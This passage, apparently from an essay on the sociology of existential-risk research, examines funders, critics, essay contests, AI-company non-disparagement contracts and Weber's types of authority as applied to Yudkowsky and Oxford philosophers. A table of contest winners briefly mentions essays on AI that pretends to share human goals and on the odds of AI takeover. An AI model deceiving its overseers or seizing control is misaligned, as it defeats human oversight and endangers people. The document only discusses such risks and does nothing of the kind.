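These thresholds required slightly weaker evidence from sceptics than from people who were already worried. An estimate of 15% means odds of 3 to 17. Lowering it to 7% divides those odds by about 2.3, while raising it to 35% multiplies them by about 3. But an essay that doubled the estimate to 30% would not have crossed the upper threshold.

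In comments collected in *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, Beckstead asked readers what changes would produce entries that could change the fund's mind. They had plenty of suggestions:

- allow six months or a year for entries instead of about three months
- pay for small changes in the fund's estimates as well as large ones
- add judges who were less worried about AI
- have somebody read every entry, since half the winners of another recent contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum
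- accept essays about what to do, and about the danger that AI would concentrate power, as well as estimates of when AI would arrive and whether people would lose control of it

One reader thought it strange to award so much money for changing a few people's minds instead of for arguments that would persuade many. Beckstead defended the focus on probabilities as the simplest way to identify ideas that might change what the fund paid for. This was sensible for a fund trying to improve its own decisions, but it left critics who thought the fund should not be making those decisions at all with no obvious way to win.

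Open Philanthropy held a similar competition in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, and this time the sponsor survived to pay the winners. It received 135 entries and divided $225,000 among six of them. The winners disagreed with much of what people worried about AI believed:

| Prize | Main argument |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | Interest rates suggest that markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
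| $50,000 | Human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
| $37,500 | AI that pretends to share our goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Comparisons with past events give a fairly low starting estimate for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Once we allow for uncertainty about each step, most possible futures carry a low risk from AI |

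The judges said they did not endorse every argument, and AI has since advanced much faster than the essay about interest rates implied. All six winners gave reasons to worry less or to expect powerful AI later, and Open Philanthropy, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk, paid them for it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it punishes disagreement about AI. But none of the six disputed its values or its right to set priorities, so the contest is only weak evidence about how it would treat a critic like Cremer.

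We also can't learn much about selection from a prize, because someone can win $50,000 for an essay and still be unable to make a living in the field. We would learn more from knowing how many winners, and how many equally good losers, later got long grants or permanent posts.

### A salaried critic and a workshop

GPI paid Thorstad to work as a researcher while he wrote many papers against longtermism. Besides presenting the model in which reducing risk looks much less valuable, he argued that strong longtermism is true of far fewer decisions than its supporters think. For most choices, he said, the best option for the far future is not much better than the best option for the next few decades, because we can rarely predict how long an action's effects will last.

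In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter tried to answer David Thorstad. Thorstad had accepted that longtermism was probably right about one decision, the US Congress's funding of the Spaceguard Survey to look for dangerous asteroids. The commenter asked why the same reasoning would not apply to better asteroid monitoring today. Thorstad had also cited doubts about studies that trace modern differences between societies to events centuries ago. The commenter replied that the case for asteroid monitoring does not depend on those studies.

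Critics say they want people to respond this way, by looking for flaws in the argument. The response is evidence against retaliation at GPI, which received Open Philanthropy funding throughout. It is weaker evidence about how critics who reject his mathematical methods are treated.

On 11–14 May 2023, FHI and CSER, the institutes where Cremer and Kemp had worked, brought a wider range of critics together at a workshop on pluralism in existential-risk studies. Pluralism here meant using different methods, values and ideas about what the field is for. A group of participants then published a statement in favour of pluralism. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was the main author, and eighteen people signed the statement, including Beard, Sandberg, Thorstad and Jehn. Neither Cremer nor Kemp signed, and no one signed as a grantmaker.

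The signatories gave four reasons for pluralism:

1. The evidence about existential risks is so thin that no single approach has earned a monopoly, so it is prudent to try several.
2. People who disagree can discover things that none of them would have found alone.
3. Reducing risk is partly political, and a broad coalition has more influence than a narrow one.
4. Nobody can be certain which moral theory is right.

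The signatories also wanted the power to fund research to be spread across the community instead of held by a few funders. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, and require influential people to give up some of their power. The statement has no timetable, budget, or explanation of how to persuade donors to let others decide how their money is spent.

The response on the forum was mostly unfriendly. One commenter wanted the signatories to say which approaches deserved more attention and which did not. John Halstead, who had worked on climate change and existential risk, said that appeals to diversity on the forum had really been appeals to join left-wing movements. Halstead asked whether, if differences are a strength, the signatories also wanted more homophobes and more supporters of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Futerman called this an accusation of bad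 faith and threatened to report Halstead to the moderators. Halstead refused to withdraw it.

Halstead was right that a call for pluralism needs to explain its limits, and Futerman conceded that the limits were hard to set. But the claim that the signatories wanted to merge effective altruism into Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, had little basis in what they had written. Futerman pointed out that CSER's best-known work included the framework by Liu and colleagues, which is not about street protest.

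Someone who knew CSER's internal discussions replied that most of its staff regularly rejected the activist outlook outsiders associated with it, but that outlook's supporters were louder than everyone else and crowded out other unorthodox views. If so, a group whose members are themselves dissenters can still discourage dissent, without any funder's involvement.

The workshop shows that by 2023 researchers at both institutes could publicly criticise the power of funders. According to Ough's dates, FHI's director, Bostrom, was suspended from Oxford at the time, so the workshop is little evidence of how he would have responded to such criticism. FHI closed less than a year later.

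### What Cremer asked for

In response to the funders' offers, Cremer sent them *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of reforms she had drawn up with Kemp's advice. She wanted the movement to hire someone to implement the proposals she was fairly sure about, and she listed separately those that needed more research. She said she would write out her reasons only if the funders clearly signalled that this was worth her time.

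Some proposals were ordinary good governance. Institutions would list their funders on their websites, report conflicts of interest in detail and protect whistleblowers. Others aimed to make the movement less deferential to its leaders. At conferences, prominent effective altruists would debate outsiders and lesser-known members instead of giving friendly "fireside chats". Once a year, members would vote on their biggest worries about the central organisations, and one of those organisations would promise in advance to address the top few.

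Her most ambitious proposals concerned money. Within five years, groups would make funding decisions collectively, starting with small sums in an uncontroversial area and comparing different voting systems, always giving experts appropriate weight. Meanwhile, a random sample of effective altruists would review the decisions of one existing grant committee. She was less sure about some other ideas, including a separate foundation to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy, which independent people would run with a guaranteed minimum budget.

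Some of this happened in part, though Cremer's list was not necessarily the reason:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | No known scheme covers the whole movement |
| Detailed reporting of conflicts of interest | Open Philanthropy published its policy, but individual disclosures remain private |
| Half as much reliance on the movement's funders within five years | Some groups limit their dependence on one donor, but Coefficient Giving provided an estimated 72% of the AI safety money from major grantmakers in 2025 |
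| Collective funding decisions | The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors in 2022, then collapsed |
| An internal red team | The movement ran contests instead |
| An independent foundation to investigate the movement | None is known |

Cremer met MacAskill to discuss the list. Writing as CarlaZoeC, she said she afterwards emailed him concrete steps for testing decentralised funding and offered advice, but thought somebody else should lead the work. By her account, he told her he was busy and would pass it on to his team, and she never heard from them. MacAskill's own account is missing, apart from tweets after the FTX collapse in which, as Cremer describes them, he said he had been wrong to give such measures low priority.

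In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an article for Vox, Cremer recalled warning on a podcast six months before the collapse that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She wrote that she had failed to get a single suggestion adopted. She complained that effective altruists had congratulated themselves on their essay contest and left 253 comments about her paper, but had kept everything that mattered the same.

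That was slightly too harsh even then, because the Future Fund had tried regranting, which CarlaZoeC herself had praised, though she thought the fund hadn't collected data on whether the method worked. Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared the Vox article on the forum, where the commenter JWS thought several of Cremer's concerns were legitimate and hoped she would not give up on the movement. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* also expresses surprise that so few people discussed adopting her reforms after FTX collapsed, since whistleblower protection seemed obviously worthwhile.

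Cremer called her reforms standard measures against misconduct in large organisations. With them in place, she argued, a whistleblower might have come forward, or cautious people might have had a say in whether to accept Bankman-Fried's money. She did not claim that the reforms would certainly have prevented the FTX disaster. These measures would mostly help people who already had something to report and were afraid to do so, which means they would reduce retaliation and self-censorship more than selection.

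The funding proposals deal with selection, but they have problems. Suppose an institute receives £900,000 a year from the movement's funders and £100,000 from elsewhere. To halve its reliance on the movement, from 90% of its budget to 45%, without giving up any money, it would have to raise another £1 million a year from outsiders. If it found no new donors, it would have to cut its budget to about £180,000. The rule would do the most harm to work on new and unpopular subjects, which have the fewest alternative donors.

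One critic of Cremer and Kemp thought democratic funding would rule out "hits-based" giving, in which a donor backs many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly. Committees do tend to prefer projects that nobody strongly dislikes, but a funder could leave most grants to individual grantmakers and give a citizens' assembly part of the budget. Another commenter suggested having an assembly allocate Open Philanthropy's money for existential risk, and wondered whether its choices would differ much from Open Philanthropy's if all its advice came from Open Philanthropy's staff.

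Much of Cremer's list would also shift power within effective altruism rather than give it to the public. In the 2019 survey, about 70% of effective altruists called themselves utilitarians, so a random panel of twenty would include around fourteen. Such a panel might catch favouritism among a small group of friends, but it would probably share most of the committee's moral assumptions.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

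In 2024 the funder Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which received less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones in the near future. It did not publish a list of these causes, but a commenter said they included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, research on digital minds, and gene editing. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees and said that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

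Habryka was sceptical of the official explanation that the donors had limited capacity. He thought they either doubted that this work was valuable or feared that strange causes would damage their reputation. Moskovitz first said Habryka was basically right about the second reason, but added that the damage affected the whole movement, not just the donors. He later withdrew his agreement because readers kept reducing his explanation to public relations.

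Moskovitz said he was also short of energy, attention and political influence. He found the couple's political work stressful and feared retribution for it. He had thought about insects for a long time but was not convinced that they deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to leave work on insects to somebody who felt strongly about it.

One commenter suggested giving another organisation a large endowment so that the donors would not have to answer for its choices. Moskovitz had proposed this himself, but his team had talked him out of it. He said people in San Francisco still blamed him and his wife for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a group they had funded backed Boudin years later. Donors have less reason to give up control of their money if critics still hold them responsible for how it is used.

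Good Ventures also withdrew support from much of the rationalist movement. Moskovitz objected to "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its social consequences, because he thought it made room for people with offensive opinions. He said he had made the exclusion broad because he did not have time to assess everyone and did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. Habryka thought this was closer to a blacklist than a change of priorities, and wanted Open Philanthropy to judge each group by its effect on the risk from AI.

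The cuts are much better described as selection than as direct retaliation. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, decided which ideas and communities he was willing to stand behind, and people who worked on others had to find money elsewhere. Habryka had criticised Open Philanthropy for years, and organisations close to him lost access to Moskovitz's money. But the cuts also hit people who worked on shrimp welfare, and Moskovitz blamed the rationalists' norms, not their attacks on funders.

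Criticism was still part of the reason Moskovitz funded fewer causes. He said he was reducing his "attack surface", meaning his exposure to attacks from effective altruists who wanted to argue about the boundaries of what he funded. He would not describe individual decisions in more detail for the same reason. Most of the people who lost funding were not the ones who had argued with him.

A donor who keeps excluded topics secret can discourage far more work than intended. Suppose a donor rules out three of twelve unusual topics without saying which. If applicants have no other information, each topic has a 25% chance of being excluded. Applicants who won't accept a risk above 10% would then avoid all twelve topics, but they would avoid only three if the donor published the list.

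Habryka, who is hostile to Open Philanthropy, described something similar there. He said in a podcast that a project had to be good and also pose an obviously low risk to the donors' reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy sent the podcast a written response instead of a guest.

After Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it, and that as far as he knew nobody had lost a job over the disagreement. This admission is the best evidence of self-censorship in the record because it came from the donor himself. But it mainly concerns grantmakers, not scholars who wanted to publish a critique.

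Habryka and Moskovitz both wanted more donors. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to support projects that could have helped other donors give money, including Lightspeed Grants, and had discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. He had become less concerned about the need for more donors when FTX arrived. One commenter saw a conflict between Moskovitz's wish for more donors and his wish to protect the movement's reputation, since new donors might be less careful about it than he was.

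Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about what would attract those donors. Habryka argued that the field's strangest work had drawn in Tallinn, Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and that abandoning it would drive such people away. Moskovitz replied that Habryka might instead take the cuts as evidence of how unattractive some of these ideas were to people whose support he needed.

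By October 2025, Good Ventures had partly changed its mind and was again willing to consider funding research on digital minds, some work on the long-term future, and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups. The change on policy groups suggests that political outlook had affected which groups could get its money.

### Contracts at the AI companies

Many people who study catastrophic risks from AI now work for the companies that build it. At those companies, the evidence of direct retaliation includes written contracts. Someone on the forum suggested that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant had helped OpenAI silence its critics. Karnofsky replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it.

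In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released most former staff from the promise. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

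A threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. Suppose a former researcher holds $1 million in a company's shares and believes that criticizing the company carries a 5% chance of losing them. The expected cost of speaking out is then $50,000, equal to the largest prize in the AI Worldviews Contest. No known grant agreement in existential-risk research contains a comparable penalty for criticism.

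Since January 2026, a California law has forbidden large AI developers to punish staff who handle critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to certain managers. The companies must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers. The law is close to the first item on Cremer's list, but it does not cover someone who works for a charity or university, or who wants to publish a paper that a funder might dislike.

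## Academic authority and founder authority compared

Most influence over existential-risk research comes from people whose judgment researchers trust or whose money they need, though an AI company can also use a contract to keep a researcher quiet. Critics usually complain about Oxford philosophers, but much of the field's thinking about AI came from Yudkowsky, who has no degree and has never held a university post. If professors are easier to challenge than self-taught founders, the complaint about Oxford is weaker.

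### Weber's three types

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, gave the classic account of why people accept that someone has a right to lead them. The German sociologist described three grounds:

- Traditional authority depends on respect for long-standing customs and for whoever holds a position under them, such as a hereditary king.
- Legal-rational authority depends on impersonal rules. People obey an official only within the limits of the office.
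- Charismatic authority depends on devotion to someone whom followers consider exceptional, such as a prophet or a war hero.

Officials have training, a fixed salary and superiors who can hear complaints. A charismatic leader's disciples have no salaries or careers and live on gifts, and the leader's authority lasts only while they believe in it. For Weber, charisma depended only on how followers see the leader, so even a swindler could have it. The idea fitted a writer and his readers from the start. According to Noema's *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma*, Weber revived this obscure religious term in 1910 after meeting the poet Stefan George, whose admirers treated him as almost divine.

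Charisma is unstable, because disciples want families and secure incomes, and someone eventually has to replace the leader. Weber wrote that in the long run most followers "make their living" from their calling. The group then acquires salaries, entrance tests and rules of succession, a process Weber called routinisation.

He expected real cases to mix the types. An Oxford professor holds an office with rules, but also benefits from the prestige of a very old university and may have devoted admirers.

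Weber reserved the term "authority" for the power to give orders that people feel they ought to obey. A monopolist who dictates terms and a skilled debater who wins people over both have influence, but not authority in this sense. By this strict standard, nobody in existential-risk research has much authority outside their own organisation, but Weber's types of authority are still useful for comparing people's reasons for following someone.

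### The essayist, the philosophers and the grantmaker

Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago and won most of his following through online essays and a long Harry Potter fan fiction. According to Transformer, many of today's leading AI safety researchers say these writings helped draw them into the field. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill also have admirers, but they had Oxford posts, journal articles and books from major publishers as well.

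A grantmaker can have influence without admirers or publications. An applicant can think a funder is wrong about everything and still take the money, so Weber would have called this economic power. But grantmakers usually claim some knowledge too. Taillandier and colleagues argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their philanthropy. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, said the movement's appeal was that it gave donors an "off-the-shelf methodology". Donors therefore also defer to whoever supplies the method.

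### Getting in

Academics gain their standing through examinations and appointments. MacAskill earned a doctorate at Oxford and became an associate professor there, so examiners and a hiring committee had assessed his work years before *What We Owe the Future* made him famous.

Yudkowsky gained his authority from readers who decided he was worth following, rather than by appointment. The community that grew up around him now has its own entry requirements. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, has seen applications rise about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University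 and Meta, said in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion* (2025) that gatherings like MATS were a more important way into AI safety than academia.

This looks like what Weber called routinisation. He thought a charismatic movement would begin to test its recruits, but that charisma itself could not be taught. Because MATS teaches, it is closer in that respect to a university than to a circle of disciples.

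A grantmaker only has to convince whoever controls the money. Karnofsky came from a hedge fund and had no academic record in AI or philosophy, but Moskovitz and Tuna trusted his judgment.

### Correcting mistakes

Scholars can build a career on finding faults in each other's work, but the process can be slow. Ten years passed before Thompson showed that the Hong–Page theorem was false as published, and Cremer and Kemp still relied on it seven years later.

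Some criticism of Bostrom's work on AI appeared outside academic journals. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute about the case made in books like *Superintelligence*. Much of that case assumes that one AI system will suddenly become far more capable than anything else in the world. If AI improves gradually, people could notice and fix problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The institute published the interview on its own website, although Bostrom, its director, had written the best-known version of the argument.

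Two years later, Garfinkel turned to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should give those estimates no more weight than they would give to any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He listed predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first.
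- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world, without needing much computing power.

The first two predictions failed. The third looks weaker now in one important respect, because AI progress has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. But AI has advanced so fast since 2022 that Yudkowsky's general warning looks much better than his early dates.

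Garfinkel admitted to cherry-picking these examples and said a balanced list would make Yudkowsky look better. He also noted that Yudkowsky had often warned people against too much deference. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not shown that the bad predictions offset Yudkowsky's unusually long experience of the subject.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. Cautious experts may look more reliable only because they have made few bold claims. Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his outlook seriously. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%, a funder could halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%, which is twice what the funder would get by ignoring him.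 Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely decide whether a grant in AI safety was worthwhile.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, thought the exact numbers mattered a great deal. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000, so that work loses almost all its value. At 50%, it loses only half. Shah is right about funders who accept Yudkowsky's number. Those who followed Ngo's advice and halved it would still have good reason to fund work on pandemics.

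The discussion was open and technically serious, but it could not settle anything. Yudkowsky did not have time to check the post beforehand, and nobody could require him to answer it. A journal's editors could not have forced him to change his mind either, but they could have asked him for a reply and published it alongside the post.

In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel observed that the essay caused a big reaction despite containing no substantial new arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. That is fairly good evidence that its influence came from charisma, in Weber's sense, rather than persuasion. Still, it can be reasonable to worry when someone who has studied a danger for twenty years gives up hope, even if they don't explain why.

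A grantmaker's mistakes are harder to spot, because a good project that fails to get money may never exist. Karnofsky changed his mind about AI and published an account of why he had been dismissive. Garfinkel counts this in Karnofsky's favour, but no referee or voter could have made him reconsider.

### What disagreement costs

Disagreeing with Yudkowsky can carry little professional risk. The economist Robin Hanson argued with him at length in 2008 about how suddenly AI would advance. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with Hanson's name first on the cover. Hanson was a professor at George Mason University, so his salary did not depend on anyone in the rationalist movement.

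Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes Yudkowsky as someone who surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and mostly stays out of community organising, but it also says that many of those drawn in by his essays want a trustworthy authority anyway. Transformer reports that some AI safety researchers live with, date and work with one another. A researcher in that position could lose a great deal by becoming unpopular, even if Yudkowsky himself welcomed the argument.

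In universities, how much critics suffer professionally depends partly on what they criticize. Garfinkel questioned the classic arguments while working at Bostrom's institute and went on to lead GovAI. Cremer and Kemp, who criticized the field's values and institutions, reported losing collaborators and mentors. These cases fit the complaint that the field accepts technical objections more easily than fundamental ones, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

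Criticising a funder puts money at risk. In a forum comment, Garfinkel described GovAI as "funding constrained" and said it had not yet secured enough money to continue at its current size for the next couple of years. The head of such a group can dispute Yudkowsky's forecasts without endangering anyone's salary, but takes a much bigger risk by attacking a likely donor.

Employers can have the same effect. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, and that most of their comments were about how the research would look. Researchers who expected the company to block a paper were less willing to start work on it. OpenAI has the offices and hierarchy of Weber's legal-rational type of authority, but these evidently do not guarantee open debate.

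### When the leader goes

A university can replace the person who holds an office. The Global Priorities Institute replaced its director when Vivalt succeeded Greaves, although it closed not long afterwards. Bostrom was the only director the Future of Humanity Institute ever had. Although the institute was subject to university rules, it depended on him much as Weber expected a charismatic group to depend on its leader.

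Weber also thought a charismatic leader who went too long without success would probably lose his followers. Yudkowsky's predicted dates passed without the events he had forecast, yet his audience grew. Perhaps readers had never treated the dates as proof of his ability. Many of them valued his essays on clear thinking, and progress in AI later persuaded others that he had been right to worry.

Yudkowsky's movement no longer needs him to run it. According to the EA Forum, the team behind LessWrong became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and took on other projects. If Yudkowsky retired, LessWrong would still have staff, moderators and new members, but it would be harder to find someone else whose despair could alarm so many people.

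Grantmakers' power usually stays with the job when they leave. Open Philanthropy continued to make grants after Karnofsky left in 2024. When FTX collapsed, the Future Fund's staff lost nearly all their power as funders within days, but MacAskill remained a well-known philosopher and people could still read Beckstead's thesis.

### Where the two kinds of authority overlap

Some of Yudkowsky's early readers found him through Overcoming Bias, a group blog linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He, Hanson, Bostrom and others started it in November 2006 to write about errors in human reasoning. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a post from that month, described the blog as part of the institute. Another blogger's post, *Overcoming Bias* (2007), called the institute its host. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists an article by Bostrom dated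 the day after the blog's first posts.

Yudkowsky and Hanson, who became a research associate of the institute, wrote most of the articles. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, none of the organisations it listed as supporters paid the writers. The institute therefore seems to have lent the blog its reputation rather than money, which probably helped Yudkowsky a good deal because he had no degree.

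Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, also entered academic publishing through Bostrom. He drafted *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a founding text on global risk that Bostrom and Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published. According to a referee who commented on Jehn and colleagues' review, his second chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, was the only one in the book to focus on AI.

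Garfinkel says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presents somewhat expanded and altered versions of Yudkowsky's arguments. Later researchers do not always distinguish between the two men's backgrounds. Roytburg and Miller, for example, call both men philosophers.

The two men's institutes also shared donors. By July 2022, Bostrom's institute had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had also supported MIRI, so both were willing to back people with or without academic credentials.

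### Is academic authority easier to challenge?

Defenders of academic authority can point out that academics answer to people outside the movement. A philosopher has to satisfy examiners, referees and hiring committees, some of whom will think the project is misguided. Outsiders can also reply as equals. Crary (2023), a fellow philosopher, attacked MacAskill's and Ord's ideas in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* without needing approval from anyone in effective altruism. Transformer argues that peer review and years of training help scientists earn the public's trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of that trust when they built their own system.

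This argument describes universities at their best, but the Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that it had tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. When Oxford intervened, it dealt with hiring and administration and never judged whether maxipok was a good rule.

Accountability doesn't require a university either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that anyone could follow or ignore, whether they are a professor or have no degree.

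Sceptics think deferring to academics is much like deferring to founders, except that academics have better credentials. Few readers of *Superintelligence* can check the whole argument, so most rely on the author's standing, as many LessWrong readers do. If Garfinkel is right about where the book's arguments came from, Oxford made them more respectable without fixing a major weakness, their reliance on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Garfinkel also warns that the first person to take an idea seriously is not always its best judge, because pioneers can become attached to their theories and some are early only because they are overconfident. That warning applies to Bostrom as well as Yudkowsky. On AI timelines, survey respondents deferred most to Cotra, who worked for a funder.

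But academic habits may have encouraged restraint. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten this century, whereas Yudkowsky came to consider it almost certain. A referee would probably have asked for a stronger argument before accepting the second claim. Readers can see from Ord's lower estimate that he might be wrong, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

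A third view is that academic authority is harder to resist because it comes with money. Thorstad told New Humanist that there had been "very deliberate field building within academia", with new research centres at universities such as Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard. He thought this had worked well in philosophy because few other donors were interested in the subject. A young philosopher can stop reading Yudkowsky without consequence, but may struggle to find a job without applying to one of these centres. Blunt, in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, describes this worry as one about arbitrary power, which political philosophers define as power whose holder does not have to answer to the people it affects.

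Something similar may have happened with mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer quotes the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joking about why their colleagues had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Many of those colleagues may also find the subject fascinating. But money can attract people to a topic without changing their opinion of it, and to outsiders the result looks like agreement.

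The argument about money is the most convincing of the three, but it is an argument about donors. The same funders supported MIRI, and Thorstad criticised longtermism while working at a centre they helped pay for. Universities do give donors things a blog cannot, including students and job titles that outsiders respect. A professor whose salary came from elsewhere would be much easier to contradict.

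The heads of AI companies now combine all these kinds of influence. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by two of them, including Amodei, in which each distances himself from the hype about advanced AI and then makes sweeping predictions of his own. The paper argues that denying they are prophets makes their predictions more credible. An Anthropic researcher who doubts Amodei's predictions has to contradict an admired writer who also runs the company and may one day fund much of the field.
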